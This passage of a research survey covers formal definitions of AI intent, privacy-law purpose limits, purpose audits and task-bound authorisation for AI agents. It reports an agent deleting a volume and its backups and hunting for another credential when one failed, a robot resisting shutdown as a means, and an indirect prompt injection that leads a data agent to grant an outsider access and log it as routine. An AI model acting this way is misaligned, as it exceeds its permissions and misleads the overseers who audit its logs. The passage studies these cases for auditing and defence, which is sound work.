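*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) starts from legal sources and uses little mathematics, so that its definitions can fit any kind of AI. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. The result need not be likely, so an assassin who hits a target from very far away still intended to hit it. An agent also directly intends whatever it must bring about to achieve the result it aims at. In one English case, a man bribed a mayor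 to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official.

The weak point is "aimed at", because Ashton accepts not only an explicit aim but also an implicit one, which exists whenever the agent had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause the result. Asking a human was less likely to destroy the backups, so by this clause the deleting agent directly intended to destroy them. Ashton defends the clause as what courts do when they cannot directly observe a defendant's thoughts, and gives the example of someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head. The clause works for that example, but it would make nearly every foreseen and avoidable side effect directly intended, leaving very little for oblique intent to cover. Duff's test of failure gives a better answer, that the agent did not directly intend to destroy the backups, because its plan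 would still have succeeded if they had survived.

Ashton also defines ulterior intent, an intention to do something later if certain circumstances arise. It requires a commitment to act, and software that stops learning before release is arguably committed to whatever it would do in each situation. Ashton concludes from the United Kingdom's Criminal Attempts Act that an AI system that would intentionally commit a crime in some future situation is already committing one when its owner deploys it. This conclusion seems hasty, since the Act requires a step that is "more than merely preparatory", and releasing a system that might never meet the situation does not seem to be such a step.

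*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) develops a logic that separates aims from side effects without a causal model. In this logic, an agent can intend one thing without intending everything that follows from it. But the logic does not yet include beliefs, so it cannot express the near certainty that oblique intent requires.

### Results the agent can influence

Ward and colleagues keep Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's basic test but object to the step from variables to values. Their example is an app that recommends videos to maximise watching. Some users fall asleep with the app running, which gives it the best score. Under the original definition, an agent can intend only the best value, so the app would intend people to "watch" by falling asleep, which it cannot influence, but not to watch the addictive videos it shows to keep them watching.

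Ward and colleagues therefore tie intentions to results in particular circumstances. Let π be the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The agent intentionally causes a result if some alternative policy π′ satisfies

E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π′, with Y fixed as π would leave it in circumstances W]

where Y includes the result, W includes the actual circumstances, and neither can be any smaller. Suppose that on some days another program finishes the task whatever the agent does. On those days fixing "done today" changes nothing, so W leaves them out, and the agent does not intentionally finish the task even if it deletes the volume. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause a result only if, in its own causal model, its decision is an actual cause of that result.

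The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist being switched off before the coffee arrives. The deleting agent likewise intended to remove the volume. If the volume were going to disappear even when the agent asked a human, the task would be done today and the backups lost. That outcome scores 9, which is as good as deleting, so the agent would no longer need to delete the volume.

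They also show how to rule out intentions using a diagram of the causal model. An agent can intend a result only if arrows lead from its decision to the result and from the result to its utility. Such arrows are not enough to establish intention, since they also lead from the deletion to the backups and on to the agent's utility, though the agent did not intend the loss.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

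An AI system's beliefs and utilities are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition that uses neither. Under this definition, an agent intended a result if it changes its policy when an observer fixes that result in the environment. They prove that this definition agrees with the formula above if the agent finds the best policy under every such intervention and keeps its original policy only where that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

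*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts their account and calls it "behavioral rather than mentalistic". That description fits the behavioural test but not the formula, which depends on what the agent believes. The paper then assesses intent at the level of design, counting a result as intentional if it is the reason for an algorithm's structure. This shifts the question from the agent's intent to the developer's, because the reasons for an algorithm's structure are the developer's reasons.

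Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Other researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and another on levels where its position varied. With the coin placed directly in front of it, the first agent still carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. The second agent stopped heading for the end, so it had. On ordinary levels, with the coin at the end, an observer would have had trouble telling the two agents apart. A full test would have to fix every combination of results that includes the coin, which Ward and colleagues call infeasible. They conclude only that the coin was not a sufficient reason for the first agent's behaviour.

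Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model now several generations old, by adding a sentence to a prompt and comparing the replies. When a user who feared he was having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised him to chew a regular-strength tablet. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended its first reply to make him seek help.

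In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed if the user had already suggested a banana, but kept hinting if he had suggested an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered him towards "monkey" and then "banana", so it intended "monkey" as the means as well as "banana" as the end.

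In one test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. They also suggest that it may have known all along, and that the mention of C-4 made it put harmlessness before helpfulness. If so, teaching him may have been intentional.

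An added sentence can also change a reply for reasons unrelated to the result it guarantees, so tests like these need controls. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such controls for gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, as it reasoned about its next move in a maze. Adding a neutral sentence to its reasoning changed the move it favoured in 9.6% of cases. A sentence recommending its second choice changed the move far more often, even in 62.5% of cases where the model had been at least 95% confident in another move. One changed reply about aspirin is therefore weak evidence of an intention. Many runs, some with an irrelevant fact in place of the ambulance, would provide much better evidence.

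### Whose causal model

The C-4 test may have gone wrong because the observers and GPT-4 had different causal models. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a human version of this problem from philosophy. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He did not intend that death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. By its own account, the PocketOS agent was similarly mistaken about the volume.

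Even the choice of variables can change whether an outcome counts as intended. In one version of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main track, and the trolley stops before reaching the five only because it hits the man on it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the bystander who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the bystander intends his death.

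The verdict in the deletion example can change in the same way. Suppose the backups are stored on the volume itself, and the modeller uses one variable for "volume and backups gone". If that variable is fixed as true under both options, asking finishes the task today but loses the backups. It then scores 9, the same as deleting, so the agent counts as having intended the loss, even though its utilities have not changed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest using a single variable when the person cannot imagine one event without the other. For an AI agent, somebody would have to find out whether it distinguishes the volume from the backups, and the two sides in a lawsuit would have good reason to prefer different variables.

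Some agents may have no causal model to find. "Model-free" reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, without a model for predicting what its actions will do. The trained agent then looks up an action for each situation. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that such agents can still have intentions, much as people act intentionally out of habit. They point out that Duff's definition does not require planning, only that an actor wants a result, believes the action might bring it about and acts because of that belief. The belief is hard to establish, since a rule for looking up actions contains no obvious belief about what they will do. Ashton and Franklin accept that explaining such an agent's intent requires a model. The investigator would have to supply it, and the behavioural test would be the natural test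 to use.

### Stable preferences

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test assumes that the agent has fixed utilities and maximises them. Ashton objects that an actor's utilities may be unknown, and that the test requires utilities even for absurd situations, such as receiving an insurance payout for a plane that has not exploded.

In simple cases the exact numbers matter less than this suggests. An agent that deletes the volume must value the backups at less than the 2 points it gains by finishing today. Any value below 2 gives the same verdicts, provided the agent does not want the backups gone. An investigator can also stage the odd situation by having a human answer the agent at once, so that the agent can ask and still finish the task today.

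The problem is more serious if the sentence that guarantees a result also changes what the agent wants, as may have happened with C-4. The two runs then reflect different sets of preferences and provide little evidence about either. Methods that reconstruct an intention afterwards from a log have the same problem when a model's priorities depend on its prompt.

Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on which alternatives are in the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man choosing between two jobs with the same pay, who takes the one that would impress his girlfriend over the one that would please his parents. Compared with not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with taking the other job, he intended only to impress her. They suggest that the reference set could contain a default, such as doing nothing, and sometimes whatever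 society regards as the moral choice. If it includes the moral choice, a court using their definition would have to decide what the agent ought to have done before it could calculate what the agent intended.

### Reading off beliefs

Okcu and colleagues tried to measure a model's beliefs and values and test how well they explained its actions. They placed gpt-oss-20b in a 9-by-9 grid maze, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole grid at every step, and they analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts. To estimate its beliefs, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from its internal activity where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate its values, they looked for the scores that best explained its moves.

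The probes did well on simple facts. In situations outside their training data, they were always right about the key and the door before the model began reasoning, and right about 89% of the time after it finished. They identified the model's exact square only 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The inferred values explained behaviour less well. They predicted 29.2% of moves when the researchers made the model choose without reasoning and 45.2% when it reasoned first, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves.

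Okcu and colleagues also calculated what they call the belief-action gap:

gap = max E[value after a′] − E[value after the move it made]

The expectations use the beliefs the probes found, and the maximum is taken over all four moves. With perfect measurements, an agent that always maximised its expected value would have a gap of zero. The average gap was 0.467 without reasoning and 0.268 with it. The paper describes three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

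Part of the gap may come from how the model was measured. Okcu and colleagues warn that a probe shows what information is available inside a model, not necessarily what the model believes, and that their values are only estimates. Their test used a small maze with known rules and a correct answer at every step, and reading the beliefs of an agent working on a company's servers is likely to be harder.

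The gap is a bigger problem for direct intent than for oblique intent. Calculating direct intent assumes that the agent's action follows from its beliefs and values, and an agent that walks into a wall it has just reported does not fit that assumption. Oblique intent requires only that the agent intended something and was nearly certain of the side effect. If an agent correctly reported that deleting a volume would also delete the backups, and then deleted it anyway, an investigator would have good evidence of oblique intent without working out how much the agent valued the backups.

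## Purpose limits in privacy law and databases

Privacy law starts from the data, whereas formal definitions of intention start from an actor and work out its aim. An organisation must state why it wants personal data when it collects the data. Regulators compare later uses with that statement, so a use can break the rule even if everyone involved meant well.

### The rules in Europe and the United States

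The main European rule is Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Further processing for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest counts as compatible if suitable safeguards are in place.

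An organisation may therefore adopt a new purpose if it is close enough to the old one. Article 6(4) lists what the organisation must consider when it has neither consent for the new purpose nor a law that allows it:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, such as whether it includes health data or criminal records
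- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

Suppose a health insurer has collected medical records to decide claims. Rechecking some of those decisions for errors is closely linked to the original purpose, and customers would expect it. Most of the five factors weigh against using the records to raise the same customers' premiums, because the data is sensitive, the consequences are serious and few customers would expect it. None of the factors is anyone's state of mind, so a regulator can apply them to an AI agent's use of data without deciding whether the agent has intentions.

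The United States has no general equivalent, but it has rules for particular industries. The HIPAA Privacy Rule covers health insurers, most health care providers and their contractors. Without a patient's written authorisation, they may use or disclose health information only for the purposes and in the situations on a fixed list. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) quotes the list from a government summary. The largest item is treatment, payment and health care operations. The others are disclosure to the patient, cases where the patient has had an opportunity to agree or object, disclosures incidental to a permitted use, public interest activities, and a limited data set for research, public health or health care operations.

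An insurer deciding a claim is using health information for "payment". It must make reasonable efforts to use no more information than it needs, a limit that does not apply to a doctor who requests records for treatment. "Health care operations" is a much looser category, which includes quality reviews, staff training and business planning.

HIPAA's list is an "only for" rule. Other rules are "not for" rules, such as Yahoo's former promise not to use the content of its customers' emails for marketing. Auditors have to treat the two differently, because evidence that an action served the purpose named in the rule suggests compliance with an "only for" rule but a breach of a "not for" rule.

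Companies with data-driven products objected to purpose limitation long before AI agents became common. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) collects predictions that Europe would have to abandon the principle, since much of the value of large datasets comes from reusing them. Recordings from voice-operated devices, for example, could train software that predicts a speaker's health. Biega and Finck think the principle is still workable and blame much of the trouble on weak enforcement and a lack of concrete guidelines for engineers. They also cite studies in which extra data improved search results, recommendations and other predictions by less and less, which weakens the case for collecting everything.

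### The controller sets the purpose

Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, and a processor is a company that processes data on the controller's behalf. A business that deploys an AI agent is normally the controller, and an employee who gives the agent a task is acting for the business. The developer may be a processor if it runs the agent as a service. If the developer also uses the data for its own purposes, such as training its next model, it becomes a controller for that use.

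In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, describes AI agents as a means of processing data and adds that using one is not a purpose in itself. It suggests imagining people in the agent's place. In its example, an agent notices a trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels and transport, buys the tickets and sends the employee an itinerary. An office assistant or an outside travel agency could do this with the same data, and the AEPD would analyse the purpose the same way in all three cases.

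The comparison between an AI agent and an employee works less well when data is used for an unauthorized purpose. European regulators treat an employee who takes customer data for her own purposes as a controller, with her own liability. An AI agent cannot become a controller, so the deployer remains liable for the processing even when the agent departs from the authorized purpose.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agents in January 2026. The report is not formal guidance, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*. Its main chapter, *Data protection and privacy risks*, states that agents will not be conscious "or have intent" within the next two to five years, and that organisations remain responsible even if they try to blame the software. Many philosophers would dispute the prediction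 about intent, and the ICO gives no argument for it. The conclusion about responsibility does not depend on that prediction, because the controller's duties depend on who decided what the data was for.

### Agents that choose their own steps

A controller can fix the purpose and still not know what an agent will do to achieve it. Someone who tells an agent to deal with a complaint has not told it which files to open, whom to contact or what to remember afterwards. The AEPD says that deployers must ensure that all of an agent's subtasks are necessary and that it performs them in the right order. For example, an agent checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one name. Both steps serve the same purpose, but downloading the list would process far more data than necessary and expose everybody else on it.

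The same standard applies within a task. An agent does not need the recipient's name to check the grammar of an email. It needs the name to send the email, but at that point it has no reason to analyse the text.

Combining data is a greater danger for agents with long-term memory. An agent that handles complaints may store old cases to help it answer new ones, and a later customer might then extract details of an earlier customer's case. If a company uses one language model for several kinds of work, the model's logs can also combine personal information from all of them. The AEPD recommends dividing memory by type of processing and, where necessary, by case and by user. For example, it says an agent should not be able to access credentials outside the context they were meant for. The PocketOS agent used a token that was meant for a different context.

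Agents may also pursue purposes that nobody set. The ICO expects that more capable agents could seek out personal information without the person's knowledge, or reuse information that an organisation had collected for another purpose. They could also infer sensitive facts, such as a health condition, during a task that did not appear to involve any. The AEPD describes how small errors can accumulate. An agent sends a badly written query, receives incomplete data, treats it as complete, and bases its next steps on the wrong conclusions. Both regulators mainly describe risks, and the AEPD stresses that these depend on how a deployer sets up its agent.

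Deployers can hide drift by stating a purpose so broad that the agent cannot leave it. The ICO calls this "purpose creep" in its announcement, published in Wired-Gov's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI*. Almost anything a customer service agent does will fit the purpose "assisting customers", but a purpose that broad arguably fails Article 5's requirement that purposes be "specified". The ICO wants a specific purpose for each stage of processing, and says organisations should not give an agent access to data merely because it might be useful later.

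The AEPD also suggests fixing the main steps in advance. A law firm could set the stages of a court case by hand and leave the agent to work out the details within each stage. This gives up some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive, but it gives an auditor something definite to compare the agent's actions with. (Checking each action against the task while the agent is running is a further step.)

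### Labels, roles and rewritten queries

In 2002, long before AI agents became a concern, Rakesh Agrawal and colleagues at IBM proposed "Hippocratic databases", named after the doctors' oath. Along with the data, these databases store the purposes for which each kind of information may be used and who may use it for each purpose. Every query must include a purpose, which the system compares with the purposes stored for that data and with the choices people made when providing their information.

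Later work at IBM enforced such rules by rewriting queries before they ran. Suppose a clinic's employee submits a query for marketing:

*submitted:* the name and diagnosis of every patient

*run:* the name, with the diagnosis left blank, of every patient who agreed to marketing

The employee gets a normal-looking answer without the forbidden parts, and nobody has to rewrite the clinic's software.

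Ji-Won Byun, Ninghui Li and Elisa Bertino tied purposes to roles. They arranged purposes in a tree, so that permission for "marketing" also covers narrower purposes, such as marketing by email. A label on the data can allow some purposes and prohibit others, and prohibitions override permissions. A user states a purpose with each request, and the system checks that the user's role permits that purpose. A nurse could not obtain records by typing "billing" unless her role included billing.

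This stops people from declaring a purpose outside their job, but it cannot detect when someone falsely declares a purpose their job allows. A claims handler who looks up a neighbour's illness out of curiosity can declare "payment", and the system will accept it. Tschantz and colleagues add that Byun's method does not include a way to decide which purposes belong to which roles. They concede that it suits some organisations, such as a hospital that lets physicians open any record to avoid delays in emergencies. Such a hospital has to catch abuse afterwards.

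Agrawal and colleagues offered a partial remedy, a design that flags a query if it looks unlike earlier queries for the same declared purpose. A claims handler who suddenly opens 500 records would stand out, but one who opens only a neighbour's record probably would not. AI agents make this comparison harder because the same agent can complete the same task in quite different ways. The AEPD warns that a single delayed response from another service may be enough to change an agent's whole plan.

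Another approach is to label the program instead of the user. Katia Hayati and Martín Abadi proposed marking each input with the purposes it may serve and each piece of code with the purpose it carries out. If data could flow to code with the wrong label, the program would not compile. But a programmer has to choose the labels in advance, and an AI agent decides much of what it will do after the program has started.

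Systems that rely on declarations have some value. *Formalizing Privacy Laws for License Generation and Data Repository Decision Automation* (Altman, Chong and Wood, 2019) describes a research archive that interviews people who deposit data, then works out which laws apply and writes a licence. Depositors must affirm the key facts in writing. The archive does not find out whether these statements are true, but if one is false, it has a record of who made it.

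A human who signs a false declaration of purpose risks her job, whereas an AI agent is only filling in a field and can enter whichever purpose the system accepts. When a credential did not work, the PocketOS agent looked for another. An agent that treated a rejected purpose the same way would try the next one on the list. The deployer can prevent this by setting the purpose outside the agent's control, but the declaration then shows only what the deployer wanted the agent to do.

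### Purpose as part of a plan

All these systems need someone to decide which actions serve which purpose. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) argue in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)* that an action is for a purpose if the actor chose it as part of a plan for achieving that purpose.

Their main example is a physician who takes an X-ray at a hospital and sends the patient's record to his own private practice for a special test. He says he sent it for treatment, which HIPAA allows, but he also profits from the test. Requiring that sending the record be necessary for treatment would be too strict. If he could have reached a diagnosis through either the test or an MRI scan, neither was necessary, yet whichever he chose would have been for diagnosis. The test doesn't have to succeed either, because it may have been an attempt at diagnosis even if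 it fails to produce one.

Tschantz and colleagues formalize purpose using a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made over time. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards worth less. The reward r(s, a) represents how well action a serves the purpose in state s. Treatment and profit are then two different reward functions on the same model of the hospital.

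The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what can follow:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected value of the next state

This assumes the actor makes the best choices from then on. V(s) is the highest value of Q available in state s, and a plan is optimal if it always picks an action whose Q value equals V(s).

In the physician's case, a diagnosis is worth 12. The X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise he has to send the record to his practice, whose test succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose γ is 0.9.

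- If the X-ray is clear, diagnosing at once is worth 12, while sending the record first is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Sending it is not part of an optimal plan for treatment.
- If the X-ray is unclear, sending the record is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64, and doing nothing is worth 0. Sending it is part of an optimal plan.
- Once he has made the diagnosis, sending the record is worth 0, and so is stopping.

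The tie in the last case would be a loophole. A physician could forward every record after finishing treatment, and his plan would still be optimal because the extra step does not lower the plan's value. Tschantz and colleagues therefore ban redundant actions. They add an action called "stop", which is always worth 0, and require any other action to be worth more than 0.

An audit then takes a log of states and actions and goes through it as follows:

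1. Check that the log is possible in the model. Each state must be reachable from the one before, and the actor must do the same thing whenever the same state recurs.
2. Calculate V for every state.
3. For each logged action, check whether Q(s, a) is below V(s), which makes the action suboptimal, or whether it is 0 or less for an action other than "stop", which makes it redundant.

If any check fails, no optimal plan for that purpose alone could have produced the log. The physician who sent the record despite a clear X-ray fails at step 3 if the log includes the X-ray result. If the log omits it, the auditor has to consider every sequence of events that fits the log, and some of them may be innocent.

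### Reading a medical record to decide a claim

The same method can apply to an AI agent that handles claims for a health insurer. Suppose the only permitted purpose is deciding claims, and the reward is the quality of the decision, from 0 to 1. The agent can decide from the claim form, or it can first use a step to read the patient's full medical record. Let γ be 0.95.

| Claim | Decide from the form | Read the record, then decide |
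|---|---|---|
| Disputed operation: the record raises quality from 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 |
| Billing query: the record adds nothing | 0.6 | 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 |

In the disputed case, reading the record is for the purpose because 0.855 is more than 0.6. In the billing case, reading it is not for the purpose, so an agent that read it would fail the audit. The login, role and declared purpose were the same in both cases, so a database that relied on them would have allowed the agent to read the record both times.

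The auditor has to use what the agent could have known beforehand. Suppose the agent cannot tell from the form which kind of claim it has, and a fraction p of such claims are like the disputed one. Reading the record is then worth 0.95 × (0.6 + 0.3p), which is more than 0.6 if p is above about 0.105. If one claim in five is like the disputed one, reading the record is for the purpose every time, even when it turns out to add nothing.

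Under this definition, an agent that decided the disputed claim without opening the record would also fail the audit, because it passed up the better plan. Because the reward depends only on the quality of decisions, any improvement above about 0.03 would justify reading someone's entire medical history. Data protection law is stricter, since it limits data to what is necessary for the purpose. An auditor could bring the model closer to the law by subtracting a privacy penalty from the reward when the agent opens the record. In the disputed case, reading would still be worthwhile with any penalty below 0.255, but a small improvement in decisions would no longer be enough to justify it.

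Tschantz and colleagues give a larger example in which a physician has access to a regional store of medical records. In spare moments he can read the record of a patient he may see later, or he can study, which helps him treat whoever comes in. If each patient in the store has a 1% chance of being next, reading a record has to improve that patient's treatment about 97 times as much as studying would to be the better choice. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it has to help about 9,700 times as much. They suggest that a large hospital could simply instruct physicians not to read a record unless the patient is much more likely than average to need care.

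The calculations were slow even for this small problem. Estimating the threshold on a laptop took seconds or minutes when the model covered two patients and two steps of memory, but up to 12 hours with three of each. Computers have improved since 2012, but a company's systems have far more states than this model, so an auditor would have to simplify heavily.

### Refuting a purpose and proving one

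A physician who sends the record after an unclear X-ray passes the audit for treatment, even though he may have done it for the money. Tschantz and colleagues build a second reward function that counts only referrals, each worth 9 to him. The same referral is also the best choice under that function, so they say he has "tenable deniability".

Their example does not quite work as they describe it. A physician who cared only about the fee would have no reason to make the diagnosis after the referral, so under their ban on redundant actions, the full log is not consistent with profit alone. Only the part up to the referral is consistent with both purposes. But their conclusion still holds, because a real physician who wanted the fee would diagnose the patient anyway, if only to avoid suspicion.

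For an "only for" rule, an audit can show that a log does not fit the permitted purpose, but not that the permitted purpose was the real one. Tschantz and colleagues consider proof of compliance practically impossible, but they do not think this matters much, because someone who passes the audit is at least doing the right things, though perhaps for the wrong reasons.

A "not for" rule, such as one that forbids use for profit, reverses the result. If the log fits no optimal plan for profit, the auditor can rule out profit as the purpose. If it does fit one, the auditor has not proved a breach, because the same actions may have been for treatment. They advise auditors to concentrate on logs that fit the forbidden purpose and no permitted one.

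Even a refutation depends on the auditor's model. If the insurer's auditor wrongly believes that medical records never help with billing queries, an agent that reads a record to answer one will fail the audit.

### Agents that plan badly

The audit assumes that people plan perfectly. Tschantz and colleagues admitted in their 2011 version that this standard is too high, and that some people who fail the audit will have honestly pursued the permitted purpose but planned poorly. They note that an investigation would at least show these people how to plan better. With "not for" rules, the same assumption lets guilty people pass, because someone who pursues a forbidden purpose clumsily does not match the optimal plan for it.

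Language models are likely to fail in this way often. The audit fails an action whenever V(s) − Q(s, a) exceeds 0, which is nearly the same as the belief-action gap that Okcu and colleagues measured. Their model walked into a maze wall that it had just reported, and nobody would conclude from this that it had a secret purpose. A model that chooses its words partly at random may also act differently when the same situation recurs, which is enough to fail the first step of the audit.

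An auditor would do better to look at many logs than to ignore small shortfalls. In the billing case, reading the record falls only 0.03 short of the best choice. An auditor who allowed a tolerance of 0.05 would therefore excuse both an agent that planned badly and one that read every customer's medical history for no good reason. Across many logs, planning mistakes should go in various directions, whereas an agent that is collecting health data should keep departing from the best choice in the same way.

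### More than one purpose

Most people and companies want several things at once. Tschantz and colleagues imagine a man in Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture in Washington. Driving is cheaper than flying, but he does not have time to drive to both, so he flies to both. If he had cared only about the lecture, he would have driven to Washington. The conference's auditor could therefore say that the flight was not for the lecture. His employer could say that flying to Washington did not help him attend the meeting in New York.

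One possible test is whether the traveler would still have taken the flight without one of the purposes. By that test, each flight was for both purposes, which implies that the conference should help pay for his trip to New York. Tschantz and colleagues find this counterintuitive and leave the problem open.

An insurer's agent could easily be in the same position if the insurer instructs it both to decide claims accurately and to look out for fraud. It might read a record that neither aim alone would have justified. The insurer can avoid some of this problem by giving the two jobs to separate agents with separate data, much as hospitals forbid some referrals outright so that they don't have to judge a physician's motives.

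### How people judge purpose

Tschantz and colleagues also tested whether their definition matches what people mean by "purpose". They showed online participants a hospital policy under which staff may share a patient's record with an outside specialist only for the purpose of treating that patient. In each of four short stories, a case worker shared a record. The case worker's sole goal was either to treat the patient or to cut the hospital's costs, and the specialist either succeeded in treating the patient or did not. Of the 207 people who completed the survey, the researchers excluded 20 who got two or more simple factual questions wrong, leaving 187.

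| Case worker's goal | Treatment | Said the policy was obeyed | Said it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Succeeded | 97% | 2% |
| Treat the patient | Failed | 95% | 4% |
| Cut costs | Succeeded | 24% | 71% |
| Cut costs | Failed | 17% | 79% |

The goal had a large effect and the outcome had very little. This is good evidence against the idea that an action is for a purpose only if it furthers that purpose. Tschantz and colleagues find this idea in earlier enforcement systems.

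About a quarter of the participants nevertheless accepted the cost-cutter's conduct when the patient got better. In a pilot study, one person explained that the hospital had still provided the records for treatment, since sending records to a specialist would not save money by itself. That person judged the purpose by what the action was good for rather than by what the case worker wanted. An auditor who has only a log must judge purpose in a similar way.

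The survey supports the link between purpose and planning more than it supports the mathematics. Participants read stories that stated the goal, which an auditor does not know. The survey also did not test whether people would condemn a bad plan or a redundant step. The case worker was human, and participants might judge an AI agent more by its results or by what its deployer wanted.

### Reading information and using it

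An audit of actions can establish that an agent had a good reason to open a record, but it does not cover what the agent does with the contents afterwards, and an agent with a memory may keep them for a long time. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2013), in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, extend their definition to this problem. They switch to a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the actor cannot see the true state and has to plan from the information it has. To find out whether the actor used a fact for a purpose, they compare its behaviour with that of a planner that pursues the same purpose without knowing the fact.

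Suppose the insurer's agent may use diagnoses to decide claims but not for marketing, and it sends some customers an advertisement for a diabetes app. A planner that did not know the diagnoses would have to choose customers by age or address, or send the advertisement to everyone. If the agent's mailing list matches the diagnoses much more closely than such a planner's list could, the agent used them for marketing, even though it had opened every record for a legitimate claim.

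The insurer can run its agent again without the diagnoses and compare the two mailing lists. It would also have to remove the prescriptions, since a customer who takes insulin almost certainly has diabetes. With a human employee, the insurer can only imagine what a planner who hadn't seen the diagnoses would do, because nobody can make the employee forget what she has read.

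## Tying an AI agent's permissions to its task

Task-bound authorisation aims to prevent misuse that an audit would find only afterwards. It checks each of an AI agent's actions against the task someone gave the agent, in addition to the agent's ordinary permissions. Most designs published in 2026 use the term "intent" for what they check, but it is closer to a declared purpose, because a person or a system writes it down before the agent acts.

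### How an agent with valid credentials goes off task

*Permission isn't purpose*, a post by Sinha and Zaharia on the blog of the software company Databricks, describes an agent that checks data quality. It has three tools, for reading tables, posting to a dashboard and giving people access to a table. A user asks it to check the customers table and post a summary. An attacker has planted a fake audit notice in one field of that table, with a request to give an outsider access. The agent, whose credentials cover every step, grants the access, finishes the check and logs the grant as routine audit work.

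Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection, because the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent fetches while working. A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of the table as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish which parts are instructions. The attacker does not need a password and can use any channel that the agent will later read, such as a customer form.

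Removing the third tool would stop this attack, but the agent needs that tool on other jobs to give analysts access to data it has checked.

Agents also go off task without an attacker. *When "Who Are You?" Is No Longer Enough* (Banerjee, 2026) describes a large retailer whose agent was allowed to read transaction records and write to a staging ledger. The agent combined the two permissions in a way nobody had anticipated, and the result drew regulatory scrutiny. Banerjee doesn't identify the company or the error, so the account is little evidence of how common such failures are. The PocketOS case is better documented, but the agent's token in that case was meant for a different job.

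In Omnigent, the open-source software that Sinha and Zaharia's post promotes, a person approves a purpose for each session. A policy based on that purpose then allows each tool, blocks it or requires approval to use it. For the quality check, the agent may read the table, needs approval to post and may not grant access. When Sinha and Zaharia repeated the attack with this policy, the software blocked the grant and the user still got the summary. The agent can draft the policy but cannot loosen it later, because planted text might lead it to declare a broader purpose. The demonstration tested only one attack and relied on a person to approve the purpose.

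### A certificate made from the user's request

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, automate the step of writing the purpose down. Suppose a company's finance agent has permission to read, export, edit and delete invoices, and a manager tells it to "summarise overdue invoices". Their design would handle the request as follows:

1. A gateway, which is a server between the agent and the company's data, takes the manager's authenticated message. It does not count attachments, web pages, tool outputs or the agent's memory as part of the request.
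2. A classifier, which can be a set of rules or a language model, turns the message into a certificate. This one allows reading and summarising, covers overdue invoices, and rules out exports and changes. It also contains a confidence score, an expiry time and a code computed from the message, which ties the certificate to that request.
3. The gateway takes the tools that the company's ordinary permissions allow and hides those the certificate does not cover. The agent never sees the export tool.
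4. The agent proposes an action. The gateway checks the ordinary permissions, then the certificate's validity, and then whether the tool, the records and the expected effect all fit the certificate.
5. The gateway carries out the action, refuses it, asks the manager to clarify, or holds it for review.

The certificate is short-lived. In an example that Zhu and Wang print, it expires after five minutes. The rule for ordinary access control gains a second condition:

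allow = f(identity, action, object) and fits(certificate, action, object, expected effect)

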